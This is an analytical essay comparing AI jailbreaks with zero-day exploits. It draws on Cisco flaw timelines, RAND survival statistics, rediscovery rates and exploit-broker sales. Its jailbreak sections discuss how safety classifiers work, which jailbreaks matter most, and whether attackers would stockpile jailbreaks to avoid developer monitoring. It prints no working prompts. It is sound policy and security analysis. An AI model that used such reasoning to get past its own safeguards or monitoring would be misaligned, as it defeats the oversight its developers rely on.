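# AI jailbreaks compared with zero-day exploits: stockpiling, sale, disclosure and patching

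## Zero-day exploits, patches and jailbreaks explained

A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help it should refuse. Whoever finds either one can use it, sell it, report it or keep it for later, and much of its value to an attacker depends on nobody else knowing about it. Governments, criminals and security firms have traded zero-day exploits for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how long the exploits last and how quickly makers fix the flaws. Jailbreaks are only a few years old, so the record on zero-day exploits is a natural place to look for guidance.

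In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Attackers often join several exploits into a chain because the flaw that gets them into a system may not give them full control of it. The "zero" in "zero-day" refers to the number of days the maker has known of the flaw, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study. People use "zero-day" for both the vulnerability and the exploit. A patch is the maker's fix, usually a new release of the software.

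*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the life of a vulnerability as a series of dates. A programmer introduces the bug, attackers begin to use it, the software's maker discovers it, the public learns of it, the maker releases a patch, and users finish installing the patch. The danger ends only with that last step. Some of these events can happen in a different order, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the attackers or the maker found the bug first. The paper defines a zero-day attack as one that uses a vulnerability before it is publicly disclosed.

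The patch window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw, from its first use or disclosure until the affected systems are fixed. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the patch's release to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack came first.

### One software flaw from start to finish

Companies and government agencies use Catalyst SD-WAN, a product from the network equipment maker Cisco, to run the network between their sites from a central controller. In February 2026 the public learned of a flaw in it, catalogued as CVE-2026-20127.

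The flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *GHSA-P4CQ-46Q3-JR7W* (2026), lists affected releases from version 17.2.4 up to 20.18.2, so the mistake remained in the product through several generations. The entry does not give the date the mistake was introduced, and it is not public when the attackers discovered it.

The exploit let an outsider log in to the controller as an administrator without a password. Cisco Talos, the company's threat-research group, attributes its use to an actor it tracks as UAT-8616 and considers highly sophisticated. To gain complete control, the actor probably rolled the software back to an older version, used a second flaw known since 2022, and then restored the original version. Combining exploits this way is called an exploit chain, and only the first flaw in this one had to be secret.

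Secret use lasted a long time, and investigators later found evidence of activity from 2023. The Record's *Five Eyes allies warn hackers are actively exploiting Cisco SD-WAN flaws* summarises a guide from Australia's signals intelligence agency, published as part of a joint alert by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The intruders added their own device, which passed for a legitimate part of the network, and interfered with logs that might have exposed them. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, described the result as a long-term presence inside the compromised networks.

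The flaw was detected in late 2025. The Australian agency's cyber security centre reported it to Cisco, which published its advisory and the corrected releases on 25 February 2026. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time for repair is called coordinated disclosure. The drawback is that customers were still running the vulnerable software for at least about eight weeks while somebody knew of the flaw. By then the time-to-exploit was minus two years or more.

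Customers had to install the patch themselves, and those on releases that Cisco no longer maintained had to move to a different one. Cisco offered no workaround, only temporary restrictions on network traffic. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to install the patches by 5 p.m. on 27 February, according to Computer Weekly and the security company Rapid7. On 11 March CISA (2026) added required actions and a reporting duty. On the same day Rapid7 published a full technical analysis of the flaw, which defenders and anyone else could use.

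The attacks that followed were typical of the installation stage. In March and April, Cisco Talos watched ten clusters of attackers break into SD-WAN systems through three related flaws. Cisco had released updates for all three in February, but the victims had not installed them, and most of the attackers used demonstration code that a research group had put online. Bilge and Dumitras had found a similar surge in data from 2008 to 2011, when attacks on a zero-day vulnerability rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. UAT-8616 did not depend on the three patched flaws, and by May Talos had caught it using another, similar flaw in the same product.

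A later notice from Cisco Talos (2026) names a second highly skilled group that had used the original flaw. If that group was using it before February, it may have found the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, or got it from someone else. If it started later, it was exploiting machines that had not yet been patched.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers of the leading AI models use several defences against harmful requests. One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Another is account monitoring, in which the developer reviews past use for patterns of misuse and can then restrict or close the accounts involved.

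Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read what goes into or comes out of the model during a conversation and block what they judge harmful. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased the computing required by 23.7% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions. The later version checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. This reduced the added computing to about 1%.

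Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier's threshold to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", some jailbreaks matter much more than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model released that June, sorts them by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear this kind most, partly because serious harm usually takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

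Jailbreaks also succeed by degrees, unlike a break-in to a Cisco controller. Some jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests lowered the model's score on a set of expert-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker can get past every safeguard and still get bad advice. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced one soon after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

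### The life of a jailbreak

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) attributes weaknesses in AI systems to the way training data and training method interact, which makes them hard to predict before training is complete. A jailbreak therefore exploits a weakness that can't be traced to a faulty line of code or a clear moment of introduction.

Searching for jailbreaks also differs from searching for zero-days, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers. An attacker can buy a copy of Cisco's software and test it for flaws at home for a year without Cisco knowing, but has to send every attempted jailbreak to the model's developer. Using a jailbreak in secret is difficult for the same reason, because every successful prompt passes through the developer's machines. The developer may still not notice, since millions of other prompts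 arrive at the same time and a good jailbreak is hard for the detection system to distinguish from a harmless prompt.

Developers learn of a jailbreak through that monitoring or from an outside tester's report, and they usually respond by updating a classifier. When Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. This is weaker than a good software patch, which removes the faulty code. Musser and colleagues point out that a true repair may require retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and may not be feasible. They expect developers to reduce the risk and keep the system running despite its known weakness. Anthropic also thinks that probably no model can be made fully proof against jailbreaks,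 and its draft scale allows for some that will take a long time to fix.

In the last stage, retirement, the developer withdraws the model, and a jailbreak for it becomes worthless unless it also works on the successor. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks may not carry over well between versions of a model. New software releases, by contrast, keep much of the old code, which is how one Cisco bug could survive from version 17 to version 20.

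| Stage | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A mistake in the code | A by-product of training | Poorly |
| Discovery | On the finder's own copy | On the developer's servers | In part |
| Secret use | On victims' machines | On the developer's servers | In part |
| Detection | By victims, security firms or agencies | By the developer or outside testers | In part |
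| Disclosure | Private report, then public advisory | Private report; publication varies | In part |
| Repair | A patch that removes the flaw | A classifier update that blocks most attempts | In part |
| Installation | Each user must do it | None | No counterpart |
| Retirement | Old releases can run for years | The developer withdraws the model | Poorly |

The largest difference is that users of a hosted model have nothing to install, which favours the defender. When Anthropic updates a classifier, every user of the model gets the change, so federal agencies need no deadline for installing it. This advantage comes from hosting and has little to do with AI itself. Cisco hosts some customers' SD-WAN systems in its own cloud, and it already had the recommended traffic restrictions in place there. The defender loses this advantage with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download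 and run. Its maker cannot update or monitor the copies, so a jailbreak can be found and used in private, and can keep working for as long as anyone keeps the file.

### The questions of 2018

Researchers were comparing AI flaws to zero-day exploits before jailbreaks of general-purpose assistants appeared. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, recommended borrowing methods from computer security wherever they fitted. An appendix discussed "AI 0-days". The flaws it named were poisoned training data and inputs altered so that a system misclassifies them.

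The paper's questions are still relevant. If someone finds a flaw in an AI system, whom should they tell, and how long should they wait before publishing? What would "patching" mean, given that a defence may reduce accuracy or require more computing power? The paper also asked whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, in which case privately disclosing another flaw would achieve little. Finally, it asked which empirical findings should inform a disclosure policy, and pointed to security analysts' use of historical data on the discovery and exploitation of zero-days.

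Brundage and colleagues also discussed "central access" in the appendix, where users reach a capability through a provider's data centres and never hold the underlying code. They valued it because a provider can limit the speed of use and forbid malicious purposes. Central access also lets the provider make repairs centrally. They wondered how well a provider could tell malicious use from other use. How long a jailbreak in use stays secret depends on this ability.

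### Would a patient attacker wait?

Lidestri and Rowe, who study the life cycle of vulnerabilities, describe exploits as perishable. Using one tends to lead to detection and then a patch, and even an unused exploit stops working if somebody else finds the flaw. An attacker with a stockpile, a set of undisclosed exploits or jailbreaks kept for later, therefore weighs persistence against stealth. Persistence is the chance that a secret exploit will still work in the next period if left unused, and stealth is the chance that it will still work if used. The further stealth falls below persistence, the more each use reduces the exploit's chance of still working, and the stronger the case for saving it for an important target. Bilge and Dumitras noted that criminals may delay like this. UAT-8616 instead used its exploit for years and hid the use.

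A jailbreak may have low stealth if the developer sees all traffic, which favors waiting to use it. It may also have low persistence because developers often release new models and classifiers, which favors using it soon. Both sides of the debate have to show which effect is larger for an attacker with money, skill and patience.

The answer matters because defenders learn from the attacks they see. Anthropic says it updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques. If the best attackers hold theirs back, the developer learns mostly from hobbyists, paid testers and careless criminals, and a fall in reported jailbreaks could mean either that safeguards have improved or that attackers are keeping more jailbreaks secret. Severity ratings have a related problem. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest score for discoverability.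 That score is a reasonable guide to how fast the technique will spread, but this is also the kind of jailbreak a well-funded attacker would be most likely to have.

Software defenders can miss zero-day attacks. Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. They could find the vulnerabilities only because attackers had used them, leaving files on real computers whose download histories the researchers could later search. A jailbreak that someone is saving for later use leaves no such trail, except perhaps the failed attempts that led to it.

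## How long secret exploits last: the RAND study of 2017

Measuring how long an unused exploit stays secret requires records from whoever holds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained such records for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* from a private group of exploit developers, which they code-named BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as roughly what a sophisticated state might hold.

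### What the collection held

The study covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, not counting 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent a week going through the code and the developers' notes to find three dates for each exploit. Its "birth" was the day a developer found the vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting, its "maturity" the day the exploit first worked reliably, and its "death" the day an outsider made the vulnerability public. To find deaths, the analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as dead even if somebody had only mentioned it on a mailing list as an ordinary bug. But a flaw that someone else had found and kept secret still counted as alive, because no search could reveal it.

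By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the vulnerabilities public, and 66 were still secret in products that their makers maintained. BUSBY had published eight itself, and the status of 24 was uncertain. Another 21 exploits had stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw, much as a jailbreak may fail after a routine model update. The remaining 13 were for products whose makers no longer issued updates. Ablon and Bogart call these "immortal", and a jailbreak for an open-weight model is similar.

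A similar study of jailbreaks would need a holder who had logged the day they found each one, the day it stopped working and whether anyone else had reported it.

### How long the exploits survived

Ablon and Bogart based their survival analysis on the 127 exploits that had a recorded birth date and were either living or publicly exposed. Only 63 of these had been exposed. Averaging those 63 lifetimes would have given too low a figure, because the longest-lived exploits were still living when the study ended.

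The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. Each time an exploit dies, the analyst takes the share of exploits under observation that survived that moment and multiplies it by all the earlier shares. Suppose 100 exploits are under observation and one dies. Estimated survival falls to 99%. If observation of 19 more then ends while they are still secret, and one of the remaining 80 dies, estimated survival falls to 99% × 79/80, or about 97.8%. The 19 are included in the calculation only for the period when they were under observation.

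On this estimate, a quarter of the exploits were dead within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The survival curve never reached zero, so Ablon and Bogart could not read an average life from it. They instead fitted an exponential curve, which assumes the same risk of death every year, and got an average of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual exploits varied far more, so they are wrong to say in their summary that any given exploit is likely to last for a time within that range.

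If the risk really is constant, an exploit's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay secret. One that has stayed secret for five years would last another 6.9 years on average, the same as a new one.

The 6.9-year figure measures the time until somebody makes the flaw public, which may be longer than the time the exploit is useful. The survival analysis left out the 21 exploits that programmers had disabled by accident, although the developers RAND interviewed said that code changes disabled most of their exploits and that independent rediscovery was less common. The figure also combines exploits that customers had used with others that had gone unused, since developers seldom learn what a buyer does with an exploit, so it does not measure persistence and stealth separately. None of the developers believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, though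 they had little way of knowing.

To see whether a stockpiler could predict which exploits will last, Ablon and Bogart compared types of vulnerability, platforms, classes of exploit, and open against closed source code. They found no statistically significant difference in how long the exploits lasted. Flaws in open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average and flaws in closed-source software 6.9 years. With only 63 deaths, the study could have missed a real effect. The vulnerabilities that BUSBY bought from outside sellers do stand out, although there were only nine. Other people later exposed seven of them, which had lasted less than a year and a half on average.

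Exploits took little time to build compared with how long they lasted. The median time from finding a vulnerability to having a reliable exploit was 22 days, and 71% took a month or less, although the slowest took 955 days. These figures exclude the search for the vulnerability, which developers said usually takes longer. The time spent building an exploit had no bearing on how long it survived. Because exploits lasted so long, Ablon and Bogart thought an attacker might need only a few spares for each product.

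### How often somebody else finds the flaw

A government that keeps a vulnerability secret leaves every user of the software exposed to it. Those users are at risk only from that government unless the flaw is also found by criminals or a rival state, who could then attack people whom a patch would have protected. So much of the harm secrecy does to third parties depends on the chance of rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* applied this reasoning to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose or keep a vulnerability. If rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

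To estimate the rediscovery rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined a holder who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and throws out whatever has become public. The median loss was 0.87% with checks every 90 days, 5.76% with yearly checks, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. A rediscovery rate therefore means little without its time interval. These figures cover only the overlap between BUSBY and the public. Two rival states could overlap more, because they may want the same targets and use the same methods, or less, because neither needs many exploits for one product.

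In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used bug reports to software makers to estimate how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two independent parties reported it before the maker announced it publicly. The first version, published in July 2017, gave a yearly rate of 15% to 20%, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* contrasted with RAND's 6%. They lowered the estimate in October because many of the apparent duplicates for Google's Chrome browser had come from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice.

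The revised rate was 12.7%, or 340 of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5%, but that was only two cases out of 57, and the project's records were poor. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but the project credited only one of them.

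In their July abstract, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the NSA held. They suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this calculation in October, saying that no public research shows what kinds of vulnerability the government keeps.

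That uncertainty also explains much of the gap between the two studies. BUSBY's developers chose flaws they could turn into working exploits for governments, and most of the products were closed-source, chiefly from Microsoft. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software, and some flaws in their sample may have been impossible to exploit. Somebody had also found and chosen to report every flaw in that sample, so it probably leans towards flaws that are easy to find. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug reports, testers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe bugs and 28.1% of those one grade down, which fits this explanation.

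### From yearly rates to half-lives

A yearly rediscovery rate is easier to picture as a half-life, the time until others have found half of a stockpile. If others find a fraction r of the remaining secrets each year, the share still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t, which falls to one half when t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r).

| Sample | Found by others in a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, private exploits | 5.7% | about 12 years |
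| *Taking Stock*, Chrome | 10.8% | 6.1 years |
| *Taking Stock*, all software, revised | 12.7% | 5.1 years |
| *Taking Stock*, July version, low | 15% | 4.3 years |
| *Taking Stock*, July version, high | 20% | 3.1 years |
| *Taking Stock*, Android | 21.9% | 2.8 years |

The 12-year figure cannot be right for BUSBY's exploits, because half of those in the survival analysis were dead within 5.07 years. A median life of 5.07 years implies a yearly loss of about 12.8%, more than twice the 5.76% that RAND publicized and almost exactly the revised rate in *Taking Stock*. Two features of the 5.76% figure probably explain most of the difference. It is the median of yearly rates that varied widely (standard deviation 6.79 percentage points), so a few years of heavy losses hardly affect it. It was also calculated from yearly stockpiles that included rewritten and uncertain cases, which the survival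 analysis excluded.

So the familiar contrast between RAND's 6% and Harvard's 15% to 20% exaggerates the disagreement. The close match at nearly 13% is still partly luck, because the half-lives from bug reports are rough. They assume the same risk every year, but in Herr and colleagues' data 6.9% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month and only 10.2% within a year. If the first month's rate had continued, half the flaws would have had a second finder in under ten months. The rate may fall because the easy flaws are found again first and the rest are much harder. But the count also stops when the maker announces the flaw, because nobody gains by reporting a bug that is already public.

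### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

The rediscovery figures bear on an older dispute about how many vulnerabilities there are. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) argued that the case for disclosure depends on the answer. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair matters because it stops criminals and any foreign government that had found the same flaw from using it, and defenders can eventually fix most of the flaws that exist. If they are plentiful, as Schneier thought, one repair changes little.

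Geer (2014) took up the same question in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference that August. He observed that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but not if there are six thousand. Threatpost reported that he wanted the US government to corner the vulnerability market by paying ten times any competing bid, and then to publish everything it bought. This proposal only makes sense if the number of flaws is manageable.

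Rediscovery rates do not clearly show how many flaws remain, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If all were equally easy to find, the share of BUSBY's secrets that outsiders found in a year would equal the share of all comparable flaws they found in that year, and a low rate would mean a large remaining supply. Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap between BUSBY's secrets and outsiders' finds could mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or just that they are very hard to find. A large overlap is also ambiguous, because bug hunters tend to search the same places. Developers told RAND that once somebody publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to search there.

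An attacker has little reason to guard an exploit when flaws are dense, because a lost one is easy to replace. Each exploit is more valuable when flaws are sparse, but a rival searching the same code is also more likely to find it. The same holds for jailbreaks, and how hard it is to find a new one gives some idea of how many there are.

### How long exploits last in use

RAND measured from when a developer found a flaw, while Bilge and Dumitras measured from when attackers first used one. To date that first use, they checked when each malicious file first appeared in download records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers.

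The 18 attacks they found lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Dumitraş's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months and describes all these durations as lower bounds, because the first recorded download may not have been the first attack. The method also missed any vulnerability that never became public. UAT-8616 used the Cisco flaw for at least two years, which would be near the top of the range.

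Ten months is far shorter than 6.9 years, probably in part because using an exploit shortens its life. The comparison doesn't show by how much, because BUSBY's customers used exploits too and the two samples come from different attackers.

For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The Conficker worm was an exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. In the surge after disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day, and they doubted that attackers were only repackaging old ones. Of the vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011 that attackers exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

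The case against secrecy is complicated because a state that uses an exploit sparingly may harm a few hundred targets, while publishing the flaw exposes everyone who has not yet installed the patch to ordinary criminals. But secrecy only delays the surge in attacks if somebody else later finds and publishes the flaw, at a time the first holder did not choose.

### What AI bug finding does to these lifetimes

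All these measurements date from a period when finding a serious flaw took scarce experts a long time. In April 2026 Anthropic described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in heavily audited software. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reported the costs. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. A search of the video software FFmpeg, for about $10,000, found a 16-year-old flaw in code that automated testing tools had exercised five million times. The model also turned a known flaw in the Linux operating system into a working exploit for less than $2,000 in under a day, compared with BUSBY's median of 22 days.

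Old flaws have therefore become much less safe to rely on. Under RAND's constant-risk assumption, average life is one divided by the yearly risk, so tripling that risk would cut the average from 6.9 years to 2.3. The April results do not provide a new yearly rate, but the old one very likely no longer holds. Shared tools should raise the risk further. Herr and colleagues had already noted that a widely available testing program makes malicious parties more likely to find the same flaws as the maker, and much the same applies to two teams that point the same AI model at the same code.

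But even after a flaw is found, exploits for it keep working until somebody fixes it. When the Internet Governance Project wrote, makers had patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. AI can also write patches, but checking them is slow. Team Atlanta, the winners of a US government competition in automated bug repair, tested AI systems on 63 real crashes. The best system produced correct patches for about 71% of them, but around 20% of its patches were wrong despite passing every automated check. Until repairs catch up, making flaws easier to find could increase the number of people who know a given secret faster than it reduces the number of working exploits.

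The new evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether flaws are sparse or dense. Schneier's view would predict thousands of flaws in some of the world's best-audited code. But if a machine can search a whole operating system for $20,000, it starts to look affordable to clear old code of its flaws, which Geer wanted to do by outbidding every buyer. The backlog of flaws in old programs is finite, even if programmers keep adding new ones.

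Stockpiled exploits are becoming cheaper to replace and more likely to be rediscovered, which gives their holders two reasons to use them sooner. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model within six to eighteen months, between October 2026 and October 2027. An attacker who had planned on an exploit lasting RAND's 6.9 years would now have to plan on much less, at least for software whose makers can keep up with the repairs.

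## How exploits are sold and resold: the Peter Williams case and the Coruna kit

Someone who holds an exploit can sell it instead of using or saving it. The buyer is often a broker, a firm that buys exploits from their finders and resells them, usually to governments or their contractors. Some brokers advertise what they will pay, but they seldom reveal what they did pay or on what terms. The prosecution of Peter Williams provides an unusually detailed record of actual sales. Williams, an Australian, stole exploits from an American defence contractor and sold them to a Russian broker.

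### The Williams case

Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined a small exploit firm in 2016. The contractor L3Harris later bought that firm and another small exploit firm and merged them to form Trenchant, which builds exploits for the US government and its close allies. Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. By then he had been stealing from it for about two and a half years.

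Williams first wrote to the broker, Operation Zero of St Petersburg, in April 2022, under the name John Taylor. The journalist Kim Zetter pieced together his method from court records in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, published by Zero Day. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied files from it to a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer. By the summer of 2025 he had sold eight exploit components, each under its own written contract.

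At some point Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was also using code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he then sold at least one more component. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams oversaw the internal inquiry, and the company dismissed another employee. He sold the eighth component in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. In August they showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

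On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the US Treasury and State Department imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

### What the broker promised and what it paid

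The contracts were worth up to $4 million and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That averages up to $500,000 promised and $162,500 received for each of the eight components, but prices varied so widely that both averages are misleading. Court records give three of the prices, and subtraction gives a rough figure for the other five.

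| Component | Date of contract | Price promised |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | about $240,000 |
| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 |
| The other five | 2022 to 2025 | about $250,000 each on average |

So one component accounted for half the money promised, and a more typical price was around a quarter of a million dollars.

The $162,500 average understates the average agreed price, because Operation Zero had not finished paying. When Williams confessed, it had sent the first $300,000 for Item 8, and another $200,000 was still to come. If $1.3 million was everything he received, at most $1 million of it was for Item 2, half of what the contract promised. He may have received somewhat more, because the court documents describe the $1.3 million as a minimum for upfront payments and give no overall total.

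In September 2023, Operation Zero announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) compares the $20 million with the $162,500 to argue that real prices fall far below advertised ones. The advertised figure is 123 times larger, but it was the top price for a complete chain that takes over a phone, while the $162,500 was a part payment for a component. According to the court record, the $2 million for Item 2 was consistent with a reward Operation Zero had advertised that September. The broker's advertised prices were therefore a fair guide to the price in at least one contract, but not to the amount actually paid.

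Ellis is still right that a published price is closer to an upper limit than to a record of sales. The top figure applies to a product that few sellers have, and the seller gets the full amount only if the exploit passes the buyer's tests and keeps working. Brokers also advertise prices to attract sellers. Crowdfense, another broker, publicly offered $7 million for an iPhone chain in 2024 and up to $9 million for one that breaks in through a text message without the target touching anything. Zerodium once cut its offer for an iPhone exploit that needs one click from $1.5 million to $1 million because sellers were offering it too many.

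### How the contracts handled distrust

Operation Zero and "John Taylor" could hardly have settled a dispute in court. A seller in this trade has to worry that the buyer will keep the code without paying. The buyer has to worry that the exploit doesn't work, that others have it, or that the software's maker is about to fix the flaw.

Staged payments move part of the risk of a patch from the buyer to the seller, and give the seller a reason not to sell the exploit so widely that somebody notices it. Under Williams's contracts, the broker generally paid him a sum upfront once it had checked that the code worked, and owed him more if the code kept working. For Item 8, it held back 40% of the price for later instalments.

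Maintenance, which keeps an exploit working as the software changes, is a separate service. Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams extra for updated versions, such as one that got around a new patch. In one contract he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Ellis estimates that within 12 to 18 months, the cost of maintaining an exploit for the best-defended products exceeds the cost of finding and building it. Williams was well placed to offer support because he could see all of Trenchant's products and may have written some of the code himself.

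Exclusivity is harder to secure. A buyer will pay more to be the only user, because each additional user makes detection more likely and may be a rival. But copying code leaves no trace on the original, so the buyer has to trust the seller's word. Trenchant intended its components only for the United States and selected allies. Williams broke that restriction by selling them, and the South Korean broker's use of the code suggests that Operation Zero then passed it on.

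Williams told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, although he had agreed to sell Item 1 for $240,000. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. Zero Day later reported that the court ordered $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, so his estimate may have been too high. Even $10 million is more than twice what all eight contracts promised him. Trenchant could sell a tool to several allied governments and charge each for support. Those governments were paying partly for something their adversaries did not have.

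Brokers profit from the difference between what they charge and what they pay. Two former brokers put the commission at roughly 15% to 17%, according to Ellis, which would be $300,000 to $340,000 on a $2 million sale. Nobody has published what Operation Zero's customers paid for Williams's components. A broker can earn far more than a single commission by selling the same exploit to several customers, which gives it a motive to ignore any promise of exclusivity.

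### Coruna's three known users

The first sale in the Williams case is known in detail, but there is little information about where the exploits went afterward. Investigators know several users of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, but none of the prices.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains, which together cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). When someone opens a web page carrying the kit, the kit identifies the phone's model and software version and selects the exploits that fit. Google's researchers learned the kit's name because one of its later users put a test version online with the developers' labels still in it.

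Each new user of Coruna took less care to avoid notice than the last. Researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one region. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and gambling sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets.

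All three could rely on flaws that were already known. Apple had fixed the newest of the kit's browser flaws on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. Google infers from Coruna's spread that there is an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits, and the term fits if it means exploits that used to be zero-days. Attackers had used two of the kit's flaws as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. By 2025 the kit worked only on phones whose owners had not installed Apple's updates.

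Many of those phones were still in use in late 2026. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) traced an advertising operation that used more than 480 web domains between May and November to attack iPhones in over 47 countries. Its software chose from up to four kits based on the phone's iOS version, and used Coruna for older versions. In December, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that WhatsApp would make people on vulnerable versions update. Coruna was therefore still useful to criminals nearly three years after Apple fixed the newest browser flaw it exploits.

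Once a kit is public, criminals may not have to buy it. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed DarkSword, a kit for newer iPhones, in March 2026, and that a version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Criminal groups could then adapt it. An exploit's price presumably falls as it goes from secret to patched to freely available, while the number of people attacking with it rises.

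### How firmly the evidence ties Coruna to Trenchant

The strongest evidence is in the code. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's five exploits against the core of the iPhone's operating system is an updated version of the one from Operation Triangulation, and that all five share a code base. The updated exploit checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in late 2023, although Apple had already fixed the flaws it exploits earlier that year. Kaspersky attributes this to the developers rebuilding the whole collection whenever they added something new. This shared, maintained code makes it very likely that one professional team, or successive teams with the same source code, produced the kit.

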